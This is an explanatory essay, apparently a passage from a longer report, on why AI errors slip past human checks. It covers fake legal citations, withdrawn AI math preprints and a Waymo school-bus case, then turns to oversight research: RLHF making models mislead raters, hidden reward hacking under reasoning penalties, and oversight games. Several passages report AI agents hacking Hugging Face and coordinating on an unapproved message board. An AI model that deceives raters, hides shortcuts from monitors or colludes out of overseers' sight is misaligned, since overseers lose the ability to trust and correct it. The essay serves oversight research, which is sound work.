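Such errors are still reaching courts. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a 2025 brief in which the court itself had found fake authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken professional rules, and that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute. Each of the three may have assumed that another had checked the brief.

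A month earlier, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates. Some of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so not all of them are failures by trained lawyers.

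Specialised tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. The library also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The rule makes someone responsible for checking, but a busy lawyer can sign a statement without doing so, just as the lawyers in Utah filed a petition without reading it.

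Looking up a citation also catches only the crudest errors, such as an invented decision. To catch a misrepresentation, someone has to read the real document. For a Maryland case from January 2026, Charlotin lists one invented decision and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions.

Scholars make the same mistake. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and deputy editor, whose work includes checking references. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references named articles that didn't exist, the wrong journal or the wrong authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in November, according to *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of recent reports from Retraction Watch.

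### Hundreds of mathematics papers at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

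A wrong sign is a simple mistake, and a specialist who reads the line containing it may see it immediately. But one of the withdrawn manuscripts is about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and few people can follow an argument on that subject far enough to reach the error, so ordinary competence here means a specialist's competence.

Finding an error within a day is very fast for mathematics, where errors can go unnoticed for years. But the speed alone doesn't show that a person found this one by reading the proof. A second AI system could find a wrong sign within a day, and so could someone converting the proof into a form that a computer can check. Only a catch by a human reader would be evidence that people can oversee such work by reading it.

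OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or clarify statements. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this normal for frontier research. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share with errors may be higher. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

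About 42% of the results came with computer-checked proofs, which leaves roughly 420 manuscripts for people to read. At one working day each, one specialist would need nearly two years to read them all once, and a difficult proof can take much longer than a day. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the model used $100 to $1,000 of computing per result, so a week of a mathematician's time may cost more than the proof did. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that the burden of checking is falling on everyone else.

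Mathematicians will probably read the solutions to famous problems closely, because finding a mistake in one would make news. They have much less reason to spend a week confirming an obscure result that they didn't prove and can't publish, so an equally simple error there could go unnoticed for much longer.

### A school bus in Austin

Some driverless cars use a form of routing by confidence, sending a question to a person when the system's confidence is low. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from its investigation of a case in which the person gave the wrong answer.

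Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

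The car had correctly stopped and requested help. It might have stayed stopped if the worker hadn't replied, so the human check led to a violation. Someone standing in the street could easily have answered correctly, but NTSB's findings don't describe what the worker could see on the screen or how long they had to answer. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the worker replied, and the worker may have taken this as a sign that the bus's signals were off. NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

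A clear view of the bus also did not guarantee that drivers would respond to the signals. Five other vehicles passed it in all, and their drivers could see it directly, though some may have noticed the signals and ignored them.

The school district reported the incident. Its bus had cameras on the stop arms to record vehicles that fail to stop, so someone was already responsible for looking for this error, and checking for it took almost no extra effort. But the cameras couldn't prevent the mistake. Waymo cars had passed Austin's school buses illegally at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, a month before this incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

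A mistaken "no" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "yes" would have held up an empty car for a minute or so. A remote worker should therefore answer "no" only when almost certain. This could easily be built into the system, for example by requiring a second worker to confirm any "no" about a school bus.

This single case doesn't show whether remote help usually works. We would need to know how many questions the workers answer and how many they get right, and NTSB's preliminary findings include neither number. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

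### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used a message board that nobody had approved to coordinate the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate. They focused on July 7 to July 13, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

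About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At ten seconds per message, a person would need more than 190 hours to read them all. But OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated from each other, so an overseer could tell that something was wrong from a single exchange between two of them. The overseer didn't need expertise in hacking to do this, but did need a reason to look in the right place.

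The attack lasted for days, so any monitoring didn't stop it early. The delay alone doesn't show whether someone ignored a warning or nobody received one. Fixing the first problem requires someone with the time and authority to respond, while fixing the second requires better detection.

Even someone who read the agents' transcripts carefully could have been misled. According to noze, 7% of those METR examined were spoofed.

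### Volume, attention and incentives

The cases have different causes, but in most of them the main problem wasn't that the error was hard to recognise. With the mathematics manuscripts, more output made each error harder to find because the number of qualified readers doesn't grow with the number of papers. But two lawyers failed to read a single petition, which volume can't explain. No one had clearly taken responsibility for checking it, and people have little reason to start checking a document that looks finished.

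Making someone responsible helps only if that person can do the job. The remote worker's only task was to answer the car's question, and the worker still got it wrong. A worker who handles many such questions may stop looking carefully, much as the clinicians in the medical trials accepted wrong advice, but the Austin findings don't show whether that happened here.

Incentives best explain why other people catch the fake citations that the signing lawyers miss. Lawyers on either side can look up a citation equally easily, but finding a fake means more research for the lawyer who signed the brief and may help the opposing lawyer win the case.

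Some rough arithmetic shows how weak the incentive to check can be. Suppose it takes an hour to look up every citation in a brief, and the hour costs the firm $300. If the only cost of a fake is a fine, checking pays for itself only when the chance of being fined is higher than the cost of checking divided by the fine:

| Penalty | Chance of a penalty above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% |
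| $3,000 | 10% |
| $39,000 | 0.8% |

A lawyer also risks losing clients and reputation, so checking makes sense at much lower odds than these. But the table shows why small fines may not change habits, particularly if many fakes go unnoticed. The New York order raised the penalty and paid the people who found the errors, giving each side a reason to check.

Unlike court filings, most AI output isn't read by an opponent who benefits from finding errors. If a company uses a model to summarise its own meetings, an invented decision may be just as visible as a fake citation and still remain in the summary.

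### Why incidents don't give a catch rate

All of these cases are public because somebody eventually noticed an error. Charlotin's database won't include a case if a judge relies on an invented decision and nobody ever looks it up, or if a careful lawyer finds the fake and deletes it before filing. The public record therefore leaves out errors that nobody caught and errors that people corrected privately.

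According to its description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database doesn't track all fake citations, so its 2,184 cases could be most of the filings that contain them or a small fraction. The rapid growth in cases is also hard to interpret, because lawyers may be using AI more, judges may be checking more, or both.

Incident reports also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A judge can confidently rule that a cited court decision doesn't exist, but an AI summary that slightly overstates a real decision is harder to prove wrong and less likely to lead to a sanction. The reports may therefore make AI errors look more obvious than they usually are.

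A systematic audit avoids some of these problems. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that didn't exist, using AI to separate fabricated references from formatting differences. Retraction Watch reports that they found at least one fabricated reference in about one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

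The researchers checked papers whether or not anyone had complained about them, so their audit gives a rate of fakes in published papers. It counted only the fakes that got past authors, reviewers and editors, not those they removed, so it doesn't show what share of fakes people caught. The court database leaves out the fakes that nobody caught.

Researchers could measure a catch rate by taking a random sample of court filings, checking every citation, and counting how many of the fakes the judges or opposing lawyers had already found. They could also estimate it from two independent searches of the same filings. Suppose judges and opposing lawyers find 40 fakes, an automated checker finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The judges and lawyers caught 20 of the checker's 50, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all the fakes, there were about 100 in total, including about 30 that neither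 search found.

Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker, so this is practical for citations. But the estimate assumes that the two searches miss different things. If both find the easy fakes and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap too much, and people's catch rate will look higher than it is.

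## What happens when errors stop being visible to people

Training on human feedback mainly removes errors that people notice. As it does, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones people can't see.

### The selection argument in numbers

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on some set of tasks, and people can see 60 of them. Raters mark down answers with visible errors, and training on their ratings removes 54 of the 60. Raters can't see the other 40 errors, so those stay. The model now makes 46 errors, and people can see six of them, or 13%.

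This model is better than the previous one because it makes fewer than half as many errors, and none of its hidden errors are new. A spelling checker has a similar effect on a document, since most of the mistakes it leaves are real words in the wrong places.

But training can also change an error without removing it. A model that loses reward for unsourced claims may learn to find sources, or it may learn to add citations that look real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only by checking, and that training on human preferences skips this expensive step. If half of the 54 removed errors come back in a hidden form, the model makes 73 errors, and people can see 8% of them.

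| | Before training | Visible errors removed | Half of the removed errors come back hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden errors | 40 | 40 | 67 |
| All errors | 100 | 46 | 73 |
| Share that people can see | 60% | 13% | 8% |

The shares in the last row are similar, but the second outcome is much more dangerous. Assuming people correct every error they can see, 40 errors got through before training. If training only removed errors, 40 still get through. If half of the removed errors came back as hidden ones, 67 get through. People can't tell these outcomes apart by looking, because in both the number of errors they see fell from 60 to six.

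Real overseers also miss some visible errors. If they catch 80% of them, 52 errors get through before training, and either 41 or 68 get through afterwards. Training lets more errors through than before if the share of removed errors that come back hidden is larger than the share of visible errors that overseers were missing, which is 20% here. Disguised errors therefore do the most harm where people had been checking carefully.

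The argument may also be too pessimistic, because visible and hidden errors can have the same cause. A model that learns to recheck its arithmetic after raters notice some wrong sums will probably make fewer mistakes in sums that nobody checks. If training also removed half of the 40 hidden errors, 26 errors would remain in total, and people could see 23% of them. To find out how training affects hidden errors, researchers need correct answers that don't depend on the raters.

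### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs, by rewarding answers that an automatic stand-in for human raters approved of. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per question, and could run tests.

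| Task and stand-in for raters | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, stand-in trained on judgements of such answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, stand-in trained on general chat preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the share of their answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they fell because its wrong answers became harder for people to reject, not because the easy errors had disappeared.

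After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that people thought to run. In one example, its program passed every test the student evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

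In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiment. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The stand-in for the raters received no story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound convincing.

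Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave both the model and the stand-in the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't appear. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

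They didn't repeat the human part of the study or run new training on the programming task. The original training on that task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. This may have contributed to the result, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of it. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that many companies have to cut texts short in training. They also said they withheld the story from the stand-in for people because real people can't check a long article for every answer either.

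The second point is reasonable, but in the original experiment the model usually had as little information as its judge. When people oversee a stronger system, it has information they lack. Neither team trained a model that could read the whole story against a judge that couldn't. In that situation, the model could gain reward by being right or by being persuasive, and these experiments don't show which it would learn.

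*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and statements that are true but misleading. Such language isn't always an error, so the result doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. It does show that satisfaction can rise while answers become less trustworthy.

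### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can show a mistake that isn't visible in the answer, such as a plan to pass a program's tests by copying the expected outputs into the code. Researchers call a shortcut like this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task.

If developers penalise a model for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, it may stop taking shortcuts or only stop mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied such a penalty to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts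 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the features in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

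In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Developers can also avoid the problem fairly easily by not scoring the reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning may not always be enough to catch its mistakes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to its outputs before training. The model learned to take shortcuts, while its reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. A likely explanation is that its reasoning had described honest attempts before training, and the penalty preserved that description after the behaviour changed.

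### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) stud​ies what happens when the overseer is much weaker than the system. The researchers had AI models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. They measured strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 out of 11 games.

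From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other players to vote out a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
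| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games, but an overseer in Debate would be right half the time by guessing. In all four games, the success rate generally falls further as the capability gap grows.

These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a model that is stronger still. If H is the rating of the model under oversight at a particular game and G is the overseer's, the chance that one check succeeds is

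1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A chain of checks succeeds only if every check does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. Suppose the game favours overseers by 400 points, and the final model is 800 points above the first overseer. A single check across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two checks of 400 points each, both succeed 25% of the time, and with four checks of 200 points each, all succeed 33% of the time. With eight checks, the figure falls to 27%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

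The success of oversight depends on the task as well as the capability gap. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. A developer may therefore be able to choose oversight tasks where improving the overseer matters more than improving the system being overseen.

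The games are weak evidence about people, though. All the players were AI models, and the attackers misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The measure of general ability came from people's votes on chatbot answers, which reflect the voters' taste as well as the models' skill. Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to humans, since the backdoors only had to pass automated tests. A person might have caught many that the AI overseers missed. Real attacks can be spread over many files, which would make them harder for both people and AI overseers to catch.

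As the gap grows, people may also see errors that aren't there. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that finds cancers on scans where no human can see them. If human readings are the standard, each of these findings counts as a false alarm, and the system scores worse for being better than people at finding cancer. The patients' later diagnoses would show that the system was right, but only if someone checked them. Training on such scores would teach the system to stop reporting these cancers.

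Even experts' answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. It found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible, so a model that answered those 16 questions correctly would have lost marks.

### AI critics

The main reply to the selection argument is that a person may easily recognise an error they would never find alone once something points to it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out such errors by commenting on specific lines of code.

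Most of the critic's training used errors that people had planted. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Critiques could then earn high ratings for finding a bug known to be there.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. This last result is the most direct answer to the selection argument, because people had already missed those errors.

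But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real problems and more imaginary ones. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

That work is harder in difficult subjects. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to physics problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors. The eight critics averaged 63.7% on a score that gives equal weight to catching faulty solutions and passing sound ones. Guessing would score 50% on average.

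The score rose to 79.6% when the critics also saw the correct final answer, though they were no better at following the physics. The share they caught of solutions with a wrong final answer rose by 30 percentage points, but they caught no more of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

When the researchers then told the critics that a faulty solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions the critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer. When the researchers gave them a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the critic blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning.

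A false alarm like that looks just like a real finding, so a person would need to know the physics to reject it. Even people who can follow such solutions don't always agree on where the first error is. In a pilot for the study, two annotators chose the same first faulty step only 43% of the time on average.

### Debate

Debate adds a second AI system that can answer the critic by defending the claim or attacking the criticism. The judge doesn't need to check the whole argument if an opponent can point to the flaw. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

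People have judged shorter debates quite well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. These quotations resemble the evidence, given without a verdict, that helped inexperienced fact-checkers, except that each debater chose the ones that suited its side.

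*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a smaller gain in a newer experiment, where human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who began with less confidence gained more. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). When weaker AI models judged the debates, some improved significantly and others got worse.

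*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate during training. A weak judge reads the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument before deciding the reward. If the critic reliably exposes errors that the judge would have missed, training can penalize those errors too.

Debate has a known weakness when arguments are long. An opponent can narrow a 1,000-step argument down to the flawed step only if it knows where the flaw is. A dishonest debater may produce an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The honest debater can then say that the conclusion is false but not which half of the argument contains the flaw, just as a student can see that a long calculation gives an absurd result without knowing which line is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

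Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in how likely each step is to be true don't change the conclusion. A long argument that depends entirely on one fragile step isn't stable. Engels and colleagues mention another risk, that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

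### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with grade-school mathematics. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
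2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become training material for the next verifier.

The small verifier stands in for a person with limited ability. The helpful prover has to make its solutions clear enough for the verifier to follow, while the sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

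The researchers also found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. Errors can become hidden even when the grading is perfect, because the training doesn't reward clarity.

The method requires an answer key, because developers have to know which solutions are correct before they can reward the helpful prover. An answer key is easy to get for grade-school mathematics but impossible to get for the problems people most need help with. Developers would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that clear writing carries over to harder ones. They would also have to be sure which kind of prover they had trained, because both kinds write convincing solutions.

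### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, people may not need to read a proof to catch its errors. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or results it has already accepted. It can check proofs that are thousands of lines long and make no sense to a human reader. A sign error like the one behind the withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts would normally make the checker reject the proof.

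A person still has to decide whether the computer has checked the right statement. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Suppose someone writes it for Lean as "for every even number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0". On paper, this means the same thing. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 4 − 7 is 0. Any two primes larger than n therefore satisfy the equation. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

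To find this mistake, a person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one and know how Lean treats subtraction. Checking the proof doesn't help, because the proof is valid. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so comparing statements takes much less work than checking the proof would. But few people can make that comparison for research on a subject such as Weil classes.

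The method also covers only claims that someone can state exactly. Diagnoses and most office work have no formal statement to check. Programmers can prove that code meets a specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what the users need. Common sense can help here. A customer who can't check a payment system's code may still notice that the specification doesn't cover what happens when a payment arrives twice.

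### What is left for common sense?

These methods leave people with quite different jobs:

| Method | What the person judges | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Whether each reported problem is real | Those the critic doesn't mention |
| Debate | Which side's evidence and reasoning hold up | Flaws that the opponent can't locate |
| Training for checkable answers | The answer itself | Errors that look clear and convincing |
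| Proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

Training for checkable answers leaves people the most to do, because they still read the answer and look for mistakes. A proof checker leaves them the least, because it checks the whole argument for them and is far more reliable at it than they are.

When a critic looks for bugs, the person's main job is to reject false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. The critic finds 30 of them but also reports imaginary bugs in 190 of the sound programs, so only 14% of its reports are right. A reviewer who judges 90% of the reports correctly keeps 27 of the real bugs and 19 of the imaginary ones, so 59% of the remaining reports are right. If the reviewer keeps the same 27 real bugs but rejects only half of the imaginary ones, 22% are right. The reviewer never has to find a bug,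 but the critic would be nearly useless without someone who can tell real bugs from imaginary ones.

Common sense is enough to judge a critic's objection when anyone can check it, as with a missing file or a quotation that isn't in the source, but not when the objection is to a step in a physics derivation. Similarly, a debate judge who doesn't know the subject can compare two quotations, but may have to choose between two technical arguments by how convincing they sound.

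The selection argument also applies to the helpers. Suppose a critic exposes 24 of the 40 hidden errors in the first example, and developers train the model until those 24 disappear. Sixteen remain that neither people nor the critic can see. If half of the 24 come back in a form that also fools the critic, there are 28. The critic has still reduced the number of hidden errors, but it can no longer show how many are left.

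Developers can reduce this problem by keeping at least one check out of training. If a critic never affects the reward, training doesn't favour errors that this critic in particular misses, although errors that get past other critics may get past it too. Developers can also pay experts to check a random sample of answers in full, however good they look. If the experts check 300 answers and find no errors, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This works only if the experts can recognise an error given enough time. If they can't, developers have to wait for the results of acting on the answers, as with the patients whose cancers only the AI could detect.
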